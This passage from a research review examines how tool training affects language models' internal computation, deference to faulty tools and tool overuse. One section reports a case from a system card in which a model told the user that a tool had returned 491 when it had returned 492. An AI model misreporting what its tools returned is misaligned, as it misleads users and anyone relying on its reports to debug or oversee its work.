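| Working results | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| Nothing | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| A passage from another question | 79.5 | 71.5 |
| Garbled text | 78.0 | 69.5 |

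The models mostly fell back on what they knew. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the separate credit for extracts, which is negative when the model copies something unhelpful. They report no such test for the Search-R1 models, so other training methods might work equally well. Empty or garbled output is also easier to recognize as useless than a plausible error, such as a calculator returning 142 for 93 + 39, which a model can reject only if it has some idea of the correct answer.

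### Broken calculators

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested this with 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7). Each combined three whole numbers, drawn from −20 to 20 at the easiest level, −100 to 100 at the next and −1,000 to 1,000 at the hardest. The prompt included a calculator's output that the researchers had corrupted by changing a digit (25 became 21), adding or removing digits to shift the magnitude (205), or flipping the sign (−25).

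Five models were asked for the answer. Some versions of the prompt included a warning that the tool can be wrong, a confidence score for its output, or a checklist covering the sign, magnitude and digits. In a separate task, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was correct in half the cases.

| Model | No tool, best prompt | Broken calculator, no warning | Broken calculator, best prompt | Accept or reject, no warning |
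|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 22.7 | 89 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 76.0 | 91 | 92 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 16.0 | 53 | 62 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 56.7 | 86 | 83 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3 | 83.7 | 95 | 92 |

GPT-3.5 solved most of the equations on its own, but with a broken calculator it got fewer than a quarter right. Sun and colleagues found that models tended to copy the wrong output and make up a justification for it. A two-sentence warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 23% to 53%, and to 81% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Adding worked examples raised it to 89%, slightly above its best score without a tool. A warning cannot teach a model arithmetic, so GPT-3.5 must have had the ability even while it was copying wrong answers.

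The accept-or-reject results suggest the same thing. Half of the outputs were correct, so to score 79%, GPT-3.5 must have rejected at least 58% of the wrong ones, even if it accepted every correct one. It could therefore often tell that a number was wrong, even though it would have repeated that number if asked for the answer.

Spotting an error takes less than a full calculation. The sign of a product follows from the signs of its factors, and the last digit of a sum follows from the last digits of the numbers added. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circle for remainders after division by 10 would be enough to detect a wrong final digit. Sun and colleagues found that the larger models caught most errors even in equations they could not solve. Rejection rates depended more on how many characters of the output had changed than on how far it was from the true value, and they dropped sharply for answers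 above a million. This fits partial checks on the digits better than a complete second calculation. The models may also have done some of the checking in writing, because the prompts left room for reasoning before the answer.

The experiment has a more basic limitation as evidence about training. Sun and colleagues tested no model fine-tuned specifically for tool use, and they put the calculator's output into the prompt, so the models never called a tool. Their results show that general-purpose models from 2024 sometimes accepted a tool's wrong answer to problems they could solve without it.

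### Deference in newer models

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 14 newer models that wrote and executed their own code. The 300 problems covered addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. After each successful run, the software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

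Without the tool, the models got 85.3% of the answers right on average. To measure deference, Yang and colleagues took the problems that a model had solved alone in at least two of three attempts and counted how often it still reported the corrupted number. The average was 33.5%, but the models varied widely. Muse Glimmer-30B reported the corrupted number on 4.7% of these problems and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 7.1%. GPT-5.4 nano, which was right 93.6% of the time without the tool, reported it on 60.2%.

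By construction, the models could solve these problems with the same weights when they had no tool, so their errors with the tool are weak evidence of what they can calculate. The same corrupted output also misled them much more often when it came from the code executor than when it came from the user. The arithmetic is identical in both cases, so the difference must come from how much a model trusts the source.

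Yang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning where it was available. In some traces, the model questions the output and even states the correct value, but its final answer repeats the corrupted one. The models often made additional tool calls when the output was wrong, especially with the code executor, which suggests they noticed a problem. Telling the models to verify results reduced errors for all the tools in the study and largely preserved accuracy when the tools worked.

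Part of this apparent noticing may be general suspicion. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, but also in 26.8% of trials where the tool call had succeeded. A fair estimate of how often they detected the wrong value is the 32-point difference between the last two rates.

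A working tool can also lead a model to a wrong answer, for instance when the model calls it badly. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had seven models answer the same mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions once with tools only and once from memory only. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, gave conflicting answers to 75.4% of the questions. Only the answer from memory was right on 33.4% of all questions, and only the answer from the tool was right on 5.6%. With GPT-4o, conflicts were much rarer and the tool was right more often than memory. At least for QwQ, a test that always required the tool would have hidden much of what the model could do without it.

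### A result computed before the call

These tests all infer the ability from answers. They don't show whether a model works out a result internally while using a tool for the same calculation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one case in which the model did.

Automated audits found that the model sometimes misreported a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising, usually by claiming that the tool had returned the expected result. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose answer is 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic traced this with an attribution graph, which maps how internal features (activation patterns that researchers can link to a concept) affect one another and the output.

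The graph showed the tool's result influencing the answer through a feature for numbers ending in 92, while the user's message competed with it through a feature for numbers ending in 91. The model had computed 491 while reading the description of the program, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, it attended to that earlier result, which outweighed the tool's 492.

This is direct evidence of something the arithmetic studies of Llama and GPT-J did not test. The model used a tool for a calculation it had already done in its activations. If this is common, counting tool calls would greatly overstate how much computation has moved outside the model. But Anthropic describes only one traced episode, and researchers came across it because the model gave its internal result instead of the tool's. When the tool is right, or when the model repeats the tool's wrong result, nothing in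 the answer would prompt anyone to look for an internal result.

The case also shows that a retained ability can cause problems. The user received the correct number but a false account of what the tool had done, which would matter to someone debugging the program. Anthropic found no sign that the model set out to deceive, since competition between the two results explains the substitution. However, features associated with deception became active after the model wrote 491, which suggests that it then detected the mismatch.

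### Rising scores and the missing comparison

Tool-free accuracy has also improved while developers have been training models to use tools. Schick and colleagues applied their method to four GPT-2 models and GPT-J, and the larger models solved more problems even without tools. The five models that Sun and colleagues tested in 2024 solved between 63% and 90% of the equations without a calculator when given the best prompt. The 14 models that Yang and colleagues studied scored between 66% and 94% on a set that included logarithms and powers. The problems differ, so the comparison is loose, but there is no sign of a general collapse in arithmetic.

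The trend cannot settle the question, because newer models differ from older ones in much more than their training with tools. They have also had more data and more practice in written reasoning, and many are larger. If a model's tool-free accuracy rose from 80% to 90% between two generations, but would have reached 95% without tool training, the trend would show a ten-point gain even though tool training had lowered accuracy by five points. Rising scores can therefore rule out an overall decline, but not a loss relative to the same model trained without tools.

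The same objection applies to Kumar and colleagues' before-and-after figures. Their models solved as many GSM8K problems without tools after training as before, but the training included thousands of similar problems. The same practice without Python might have improved their scores. The larger model had little room to improve because it already scored above 91%, but the smaller one, at 85%, had more.

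To answer the objection, researchers would need to train two copies of one model for equally long on the same problems, with the tool available to only one of them. Toolformer comes closer to this than CARL does. Schick and colleagues fine-tuned a second GPT-J on web text without calls, and the model trained with calls did better at arithmetic once the tools were off. But that model's training loss included the calculator's results, so it was also trained to predict them. Before applying this finding to current systems, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with the results masked from the loss and with numbers large enough for the tool to make a difference.

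## The view that training with outside help builds internal computation

Toolformer did better at arithmetic than the model it was compared with, even with its calculator switched off. One possible reason is that an outside process can find better answers than the model can find alone, and training the model to predict those answers gradually changes its weights until it can produce them without the process. Developers of game-playing programs have used this method for years, and researchers have looked inside some of the resulting networks.

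### How a network learns from a search

The method is called expert iteration when the outside process is a search and each improved network guides the next round of searching. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go that DeepMind published in 2018. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes its training loop.

The network has two outputs. Its policy gives each legal move a probability, and its value predicts the result of the game. The program plays practice games against itself and runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move. This search repeatedly follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It then takes the network's evaluation of that position and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Moves get more visits if the policy gave them a high probability or if the positions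 after them look good. After the games, training adjusts the value to predict who won and the policy to match the search's visits:

$$L = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the policy's probability for move $a$ before the search, and $\pi(a)$ is the share of the search's visits that went to that move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the search divides 100 visits among them as 20, 70 and 10. The loss is 1.18. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the policy's probabilities matched the visit shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so training raises the probability of the second move from 0.3 toward 0.7. The next search starts from this better policy and can find even better moves.

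Hubinger and colleagues expected built-in search to reduce a network's need to search internally. That makes sense if training scores only the move the whole program plays. But this loss scores the policy's own probabilities, so the policy's mistakes worsen its score even when the search corrects them.

AlphaZero trains its network to predict the result of its search, but reinforcement learning with tools usually masks the interpreter's result out of the loss, so the language model isn't trained to predict it. To train a language model the way AlphaZero was trained, developers would have to reward it for predicting, before the interpreter returns a result, that 74 loaves are left.

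### Search during training and search at play

Search improves the training targets, and training improves later searches (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If training moves the benefits of search into the weights, the network should still play well after the search is removed. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns how its environment works instead of being given the rules.

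Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Atari games and simulated robots. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0 and the full program 100.

| Where MuZero used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked only one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
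| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both purposes during training, and at play | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, and it remained when the policy played without search. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright, where search during play was still important. Hamrick and colleagues also tried a breadth-first search that ignored the policy's preferences. It did far worse than following the policy without search, so the policy must have held much of what the program had learned.

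The policy may have reached these scores by learning good rules of thumb, without searching internally. In most tasks, the depth of the search made little difference to the trained policy. Even in Go, looking two steps ahead was enough for reasonable results.

The two middle rows of the table suggest how tool training might work. Search helped the network by supplying better targets and, separately, by choosing actions that produced more useful experience. A language model trained with masked tool results gets no targets from the tool, but it can still gain experience. It reaches the right answer more often with an interpreter, and training then reinforces the reasoning it wrote before and after the call. If the parallel holds, training with a tool could make a model better at planning calculations without making it better at carrying them out.

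### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined what the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, had learned from search. The policy network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that chooses a move in a single forward pass. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well above most amateurs.

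The developers had trained this network by supervised learning on searches run by an earlier network. It learned from the results of outside searches but ran none itself during training.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a much smaller one could not, because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve these. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only if the player has foreseen the rook move. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of this third move, counting Black's reply, in the network's activations as it chose the first.

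The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could examine the squares one at a time. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that spoiled the winning move. They then copied one square's activations from the altered position into the network's run on the original. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons, the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

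They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting one of its attention weights to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the third move's destination from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

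This is strong evidence that the network uses information about a future move to choose the current one. However, Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Their selection also favoured positions where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These made up 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% of the set they selected from. The effects were weaker in the other positions.

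Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Signs of the seventh move were faint but stronger than in a random network. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disrupting the squares involved in one line often switched the network's move to the other, which suggests that the network had processed both. Cruz also found that the mechanism varies greatly with the type of position, and that the attention head in layer 12 matters much less when the opponent does not capture on the first move's square.

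In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found largely separate internal pathways for different candidate moves in a newer Leela network. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that gave too much weight to a defensive pawn.

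Processing several lines in parallel is close to the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues described. But there is better evidence that the network represents several lines than that it ranks them by a single objective, and the missed checkmate is evidence that it doesn't rank them reliably.

Sandmann and colleagues found many similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the correct move after an intermediate layer, but its final output was wrong. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. The later layers had shifted towards safer play, and 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to reduce this shift, the network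 solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

On the failed puzzles, the search used in training gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so training would have taught the network that move if the position had come up. The network had to match the search only on positions from practice games, and habits that work well in those games can override its look-ahead elsewhere. Training on an outside search can therefore give a network real look-ahead that is much less reliable than the search itself.

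### Planning learned without outside search

At least one network trained without outside search has learned to plan, which makes the chess results weaker evidence for this view. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no search program or built-in model of the puzzle, and it learned by reinforcement learning from 250 million moves.

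Bush and colleagues trained simple probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent built these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. Changing the activations that represented a plan changed what the agent did. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to play better when given extra time to compute before moving.

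The Sokoban agent's network is recurrent and runs three rounds of computation before every move, so it has more opportunity than Leela to revise a plan. Still, the agent is evidence that a network can learn to plan because a task rewards planning, without an outside search to learn from. Leela may have learned to look ahead for the same reason. The chess experiments therefore show that training on the results of an outside search didn't prevent Leela from learning to look ahead, but they can't show that the search caused it.

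To isolate the cause, researchers could train two copies of a chess network on the same positions, with one learning to match search results and the other learning only from game outcomes. They could then apply Jenner and colleagues' tests to both. Hamrick and colleagues varied the search in roughly this way, but they measured how well the resulting policies played without examining how those policies chose their moves.

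### Penalizing unnecessary tool calls

For language models, the most direct claim that training with a tool builds internal ability comes from Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, largely following Feng and colleagues' method. The models made 16 attempts at each problem, with up to four calls to a Python interpreter in each attempt. Fang and Sun added a penalty for calls on easy problems:

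$$r_{\text{eff}} = -\lambda \,\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{N_{\max}}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of calls in the attempt, $N_{\max}$ is the limit of four, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The sine is 0.38 for one call, 0.71 for two, 0.92 for three and 1 for four, so the first call adds the most to the penalty. The penalty applies only if the attempt is correct and more than 20% of the attempts at that problem succeeded. That threshold is four of the 16 attempts, so a problem can count as "easy" even if the model fails most attempts at it.

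When all 16 attempts are correct, simply adding this penalty to the reward makes the number of calls the only difference between their rewards, so training discourages the attempts that used more calls than average. To avoid this, Fang and Sun calculate separate scores for correctness and tool use, and limit the tool-use score to slightly less than the correctness score. If every attempt is correct, the correctness score is zero and the tool-use score can't exceed one ten-thousandth. Problems that the model always solves therefore put almost no pressure on it to stop using the tool, so most of that pressure has to come from problems it sometimes fails.

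The table compares the larger model with one that had the same training without the penalty. AMC 2023 is another American mathematics competition.

| Test | No penalty, % solved | No penalty, calls per problem | AdaTIR, % solved | AdaTIR, calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.0 | 0.83 | 92.8 | 0.02 |
| AMC 2023 | 74.7 | 1.44 | 72.3 | 1.02 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.8 | 2.02 | 37.1 | 1.45 |
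| AIME 2025 | 27.1 | 2.01 | 27.3 | 1.57 |

Fang and Sun report that tool calls fell by 22.1% to 97.6% across both model sizes. Accuracy changed little and sometimes fell. When they then refused all tool calls and told the models to continue reasoning, AdaTIR scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the model trained without the penalty. They conclude that the model had absorbed abilities it previously got from the tool.

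Without a third model trained on text alone, the test can't show whether access to the tool improved unaided reasoning or whether the penalty merely limited the harm. Both models had trained with the interpreter, and the one without the penalty had learned to call it more often, so its lower score may partly reflect a habit of writing code that the test didn't run. The 4.8-point difference is also only about one and a half of AIME 2024's 30 problems, although averaging over 16 attempts at each problem reduces the noise.

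AdaTIR's mechanism also differs from expert iteration. It favours attempts that succeeded with fewer tool calls, rather than training the model to predict what the interpreter would have returned. The penalty on calls pushes the model to work unaided, much as gradually withdrawing a calculator during training would.

Fang and Sun applied the same penalty to a model that answers factual questions with a search engine, and its calls fell only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. They suggest that the short training may be partly responsible, and that factual questions require outside knowledge more often than mathematics problems require code.

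### Written steps or activations

Even if AdaTIR did improve unaided reasoning, the improvement may be in the reasoning the model writes out rather than in its internal computation. When Fang and Sun refused tool calls, they still allowed written reasoning, in responses of up to 4,096 tokens.

One example in the AdaTIR paper is a candle that melts by 2 centimetres an hour and burns from 1 to 5 p.m. The model trained without the penalty writes that 2 × 4 = 8 and then runs a Python program to check. The AdaTIR model writes the same multiplication and stops. Both models found the answer without the tool, so the penalty removed a redundant check but didn't move any computation from the tool into the network.

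In a harder example, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. The model must count the starting piles of up to 2,024 tokens from which the second player can force a win. A short program could test every pile, but the model works through small piles in writing, makes a mistake at three tokens, and generalizes from a false pattern. Fang and Sun classify this as an error caused by not using the tool. Excluding problems that both models failed, such errors made up 91.6% of AdaTIR's failures on GSM8K, compared with 32.8% for the model without the penalty. Fang and Sun take this as a sign that AdaTIR had internalized most of its reasoning but sometimes overestimated what it could do. The figures fit equally well with a model that had become less likely to use the tool without becoming much better at calculating.

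To test internal computation, researchers would have to make the model answer immediately, without written steps. If training improved those answers, that would mean the forward pass itself had changed. Fang and Sun did not run this test, so their results are more direct evidence of better or more frequent written reasoning than of new computation in the activations.

*TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method with a similar name, "tool-internalized reasoning", which moves the tools' documentation into the model's weights. Each tool gets its own token, and the model is trained to recall the documentation from the token and the token from the documentation. It can then choose and call tools without the documentation in its context. On tools outside its main training data, the model produced exactly the right calls in 26.0% of cases, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier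 method. The tools still do the computation, so a model trained this way would learn how to call a calculator but would not learn to do the calculations itself.

A method closer to expert iteration would take successful transcripts with tool calls, rewrite them as plain reasoning, and fine-tune the model on the result. Feng and colleagues did the reverse, replacing manual calculations with code. What the model learned to compute internally would depend on how the transcripts were rewritten. If the bakery solution became "200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74", the model would have to learn to produce 74 without writing the intermediate results. It would learn to divide the work among several forward passes if the solution kept the steps 132, 68 and 74.

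The shorter version could build internal computation, as fine-tuning on direct answers apparently did in Pythia 2.8B. But it is riskier for calculations too large for a single forward pass. A model trained on transcripts that simply state the product of two seven-digit numbers might learn to write a plausible number without being able to calculate the product.

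## How much work models hand to a tool when they have one

AdaTIR penalizes tool calls on the assumption that models run code for calculations they can do themselves. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran 16 models eight times on each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, without tools. They called a problem "simple" for a model if at least half of the model's eight answers were correct, and "complex" otherwise. They then repeated the runs with a Python interpreter, which the models could use or ignore.

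| Model | Simple: % solved alone | Simple: % solved with tool | Simple: calls per problem | Complex: % solved alone | Complex: % solved with tool | Complex: calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 | 62.9 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 0.44 | 23.4 | 68.5 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 97.6 | 0.56 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 0.92 |
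| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | 39.4 | 0.70 | 23.2 | 8.9 | 0.58 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.9 | 96.9 | 1.20 | 19.3 | 52.7 | 1.83 |
| ReTool-32B | 98.1 | 91.8 | 3.09 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 2.90 |

Every model ran code on some simple problems, and most ran it almost as often on simple problems as on complex ones. The four models trained by reinforcement learning to use an interpreter, including the last two in the table, averaged 1.42 calls per simple problem. Six general-purpose open models averaged 0.86. ReTool-32B, a reproduction of the model built by Feng and colleagues, made about three calls per problem on grade-school problems that it solved 98% of the time without any.

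Most models also did worse on simple problems when they had the tool. Zeng and colleagues suspect that needless calls fill the context with material that interferes with the model's reasoning. SimpleTIR-7B gained seven points, which they credit to its training method, which discards attempts containing turns that accomplish nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained slightly, but it solved only 36% of GSM8K without tools, far less than much smaller models did, so its low score may be due to how it formatted its answers.

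The split exaggerates both the losses and the gains, because problems are sorted by the same eight runs that supply the tool-free scores. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. If it happens to get six of eight right, the problem enters the simple group with a score above its true rate. On average, such a problem scores 61% when it lands in the simple group and 31% in the complex one. In eight new runs, both averages would return to about 50%, even if the interpreter had no effect.

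Pooling the two groups avoids this. With the tool, GPT-5.2 falls from 95.3% to 91.5%, Gemini 3 Pro from 85.2% to 83.0%, and ReTool-32B from 94.9% to 88.8%, while SimpleTIR-7B rises from 82.0% to 92.0%. These losses on grade-school problems are modest, but Llama 3.2 3B drops from 77.3% to 34.2%, which Zeng and colleagues take as a sign that it lacks basic skill with tools.

### Whether models call when they need help

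Zeng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 tool-free answers to each problem from GSM8K and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which gave a much better estimate of what a model can do alone. They sorted the problems into 11 bands by this estimate and counted tool calls in separate runs. They found no consistent relationship between tool-free accuracy and the number of calls, although calls would fall as accuracy rose if models used the interpreter where they needed it. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved alone more than 90% of the time, and it often made no call on problems it solved alone less than 20% of the time. The interpreter helped most on problems the model solved alone 20% to 40% of the time. Above about 80%, the model did worse with the interpreter than without it.

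(The 2.2 calls are about four times the figure for Qwen3-8B in the table, although nearly all the problems in both tests came from GSM8K. The level of tool use apparently depends a good deal on the set-up, so the pattern across problems is more informative than any single rate.)

Other models err in the opposite direction. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems, from one-step sums to long chains and multi-digit products. They ran each model on each problem ten times without a tool, and counted a calculator as necessary for that model if it failed even once. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

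| Model | Called the calculator on problems it always solved alone | Called the calculator on problems it sometimes or always failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 25% |

Qwen3-8B made 1,526 calculator calls on problems it always solved alone, but the other three models mostly didn't use the calculator, even on problems they solved unreliably. Every model except Llama 3.2 3B called it more often when it was needed. Overuse is therefore common but not universal, and a model can use the calculator for sums it can do alone while attempting others without it and getting them wrong.

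Zeng and colleagues attribute the poor match between tool calls and need to an "epistemic illusion", in which models underestimate what they can do alone. Studies of activations cast doubt on this. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks at three levels of difficulty. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, such as 235 × 48. Yet a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could predict whether a model would fail without a tool. Given one task the model would fail and one it would solve, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

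Cheng and colleagues found a similar signal in their arithmetic problems. In the late layers, however, the direction in activation space that indicated whether the model needed the tool was nearly perpendicular to the direction that predicted whether it would call the tool. In most mismatches between need and use, the signal was present but the model didn't act on it.

The signal may be simpler than the model's knowledge of its own abilities. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) notes that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt at writing code will work. A probe for tool need could likewise be detecting the size of the numbers in a problem. But if the model usually fails on problems with large numbers, even that signal would give it a basis for deciding when to call the tool.

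Zeng and colleagues tested their explanation by training models to prefer solutions with fewer tool calls. On GSM8K, ReTool-32B went from 2.5 calls per problem to 0.5, and its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%, about the same as without the tool. This supports the claim that many of its calls were harmful. It is weaker evidence that the model had misjudged its own ability, since rewarding fewer calls would reduce them whatever their cause.

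### When a call pays

The reward used in training offers a simpler explanation. Zeng and colleagues assume that a correct answer earns $R$, that a wrong one earns nothing, and that each way of answering has a cost $C$, which the reward weights by $\lambda$. If the model is right with probability $p_{\text{tool}}$ when it calls the tool and $p_{\text{alone}}$ when it does not, calling gives the higher expected reward when

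$$R\,p_{\text{tool}} - \lambda C_{\text{tool}} > R\,p_{\text{alone}} - \lambda C_{\text{alone}}$$

Rearranging gives the condition for a call:

$$p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{alone}} > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{alone}})$$

Suppose a model gets a sum right 96% of the time alone and 98% of the time with one tool call. If $R = 1$ and each call carries a penalty of 0.05, the expected reward is 0.96 without the call and 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93 with it. The two-point gain in accuracy is below the five-point threshold, so the model should do the sum itself. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the model should call the tool every time. Over 100 sums, it would gain two correct answers from 100 calls, and about 96 of those calls would be for sums it would have got right anyway.

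A reward based only on outcomes therefore favours handing the tool a step the model can already do, if the tool is even slightly more reliable. Zeng and colleagues point out that a gain of one in ten thousand would be enough. But the pressure is weak when the gain is small. Their training method, DAPO, samples 16 attempts at each problem and drops the problem if all are right or all are wrong. At a success rate of 97%, all 16 are right, and the problem is dropped, about 61% of the time.

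The condition doesn't explain all of Zeng and colleagues' results. ReTool-32B was less accurate on simple problems with the interpreter than without it, so by this reasoning it should not have called the tool there even if calls carried no penalty. It may have done so because it was trained on competition-style mathematics, where running code often helps, and kept running code on grade-school problems. Its fine-tuning on solutions with code would have strengthened that habit.

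### What training does to the number of calls

To see the effect of the reward during training, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters in the same way as ReTool, with an outcome-only reward and a limit of 16 calls per attempt. On AIME problems kept out of training, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool use per problem.

Some of these calls probably helped. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 10.4% of AIME 2024 problems with the interpreter before this training and 40.0% after it. Zeng and colleagues argue that the trained models made more calls than a reasonable maximum, which they estimated from correct solutions written before reinforcement learning. But a model that solves harder problems may need more calls than those solutions contained.

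Their next experiment is better evidence. They trained the finished models further, subtracting 0.05 from the reward for a correct answer for each tool call. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are below.

| Test | Outcome-only reward, % solved | Outcome-only reward, calls per problem | Penalty per call, % solved | Penalty per call, calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 2.2 | 92.4 | 0.3 |
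| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 4.5 | 35.8 | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 24.2 | 2.5 |
| Average | 51.9 | 5.1 | 50.8 | 1.7 |

The penalty removed two thirds of the calls, and average accuracy fell by about one point. In the 32-billion-parameter model, calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and accuracy rose slightly. The only clear drop in accuracy was on AIME 2024, where the smaller model lost about four points, or little more than one problem in 30. On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the calls with no loss of accuracy, which fits the condition for a call, because the interpreter adds little on those problems.

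In this experiment a wrong answer earned −1 rather than 0, so a right answer earned 2 more than a wrong one, and a single call had to raise accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points to be worth making. A call for the sum in the example would raise it by two points, which is still just short. A penalty on calls that is small relative to the reward for a correct answer can therefore eliminate calls for most steps that a model does reliably.

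### Calls that move little work

Calling a tool doesn't always reduce the work a model does itself. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model with a calculator on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Rewarding only the final answer raised the model's calls from below one per attempt to about one. In a sample solution, the model has to make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48. It writes that 48 − 46 = 2, 99 − 11 = 88 and 88 / 2 = 44, notes that this works, and only then sends (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) to the calculator.

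The training data encouraged models to check finished work with the calculator, because Xu and Wang appended a confirming call whenever an original solution was already correct. These checks may still help, since models trained with the calculator solved more puzzles than models trained without it. But a count of calls would treat the arithmetic as work handed to the calculator, even though the model had already done all of it in writing.

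Models also call tools that cannot help. When Zeng and colleagues offered only tools irrelevant to the request, the leading models correctly called none of them in 80.2% of cases, and open models in 62.5%. The calls made in the remaining cases increase the number of tool calls without replacing any of the model's own calculation.

In one of ReTool's published examples, a tool call replaces only a trivial step. To solve a problem about divisibility by 7, the trained model ran a program that printed the remainders of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 after division by 7. The older, text-only solution worked out these remainders in writing.

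### Shorter responses

Response length is another measure of how much work has moved to the tool. While Feng and colleagues trained ReTool with reinforcement learning, its average response on AIME problems shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. It dropped sharply at first and later rose a little. By the end, nearly 98% of responses contained code, the code was almost five times as long as before, and it came earlier in the response. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to short programs replacing long written calculations, and the later rise to more varied and complex code.

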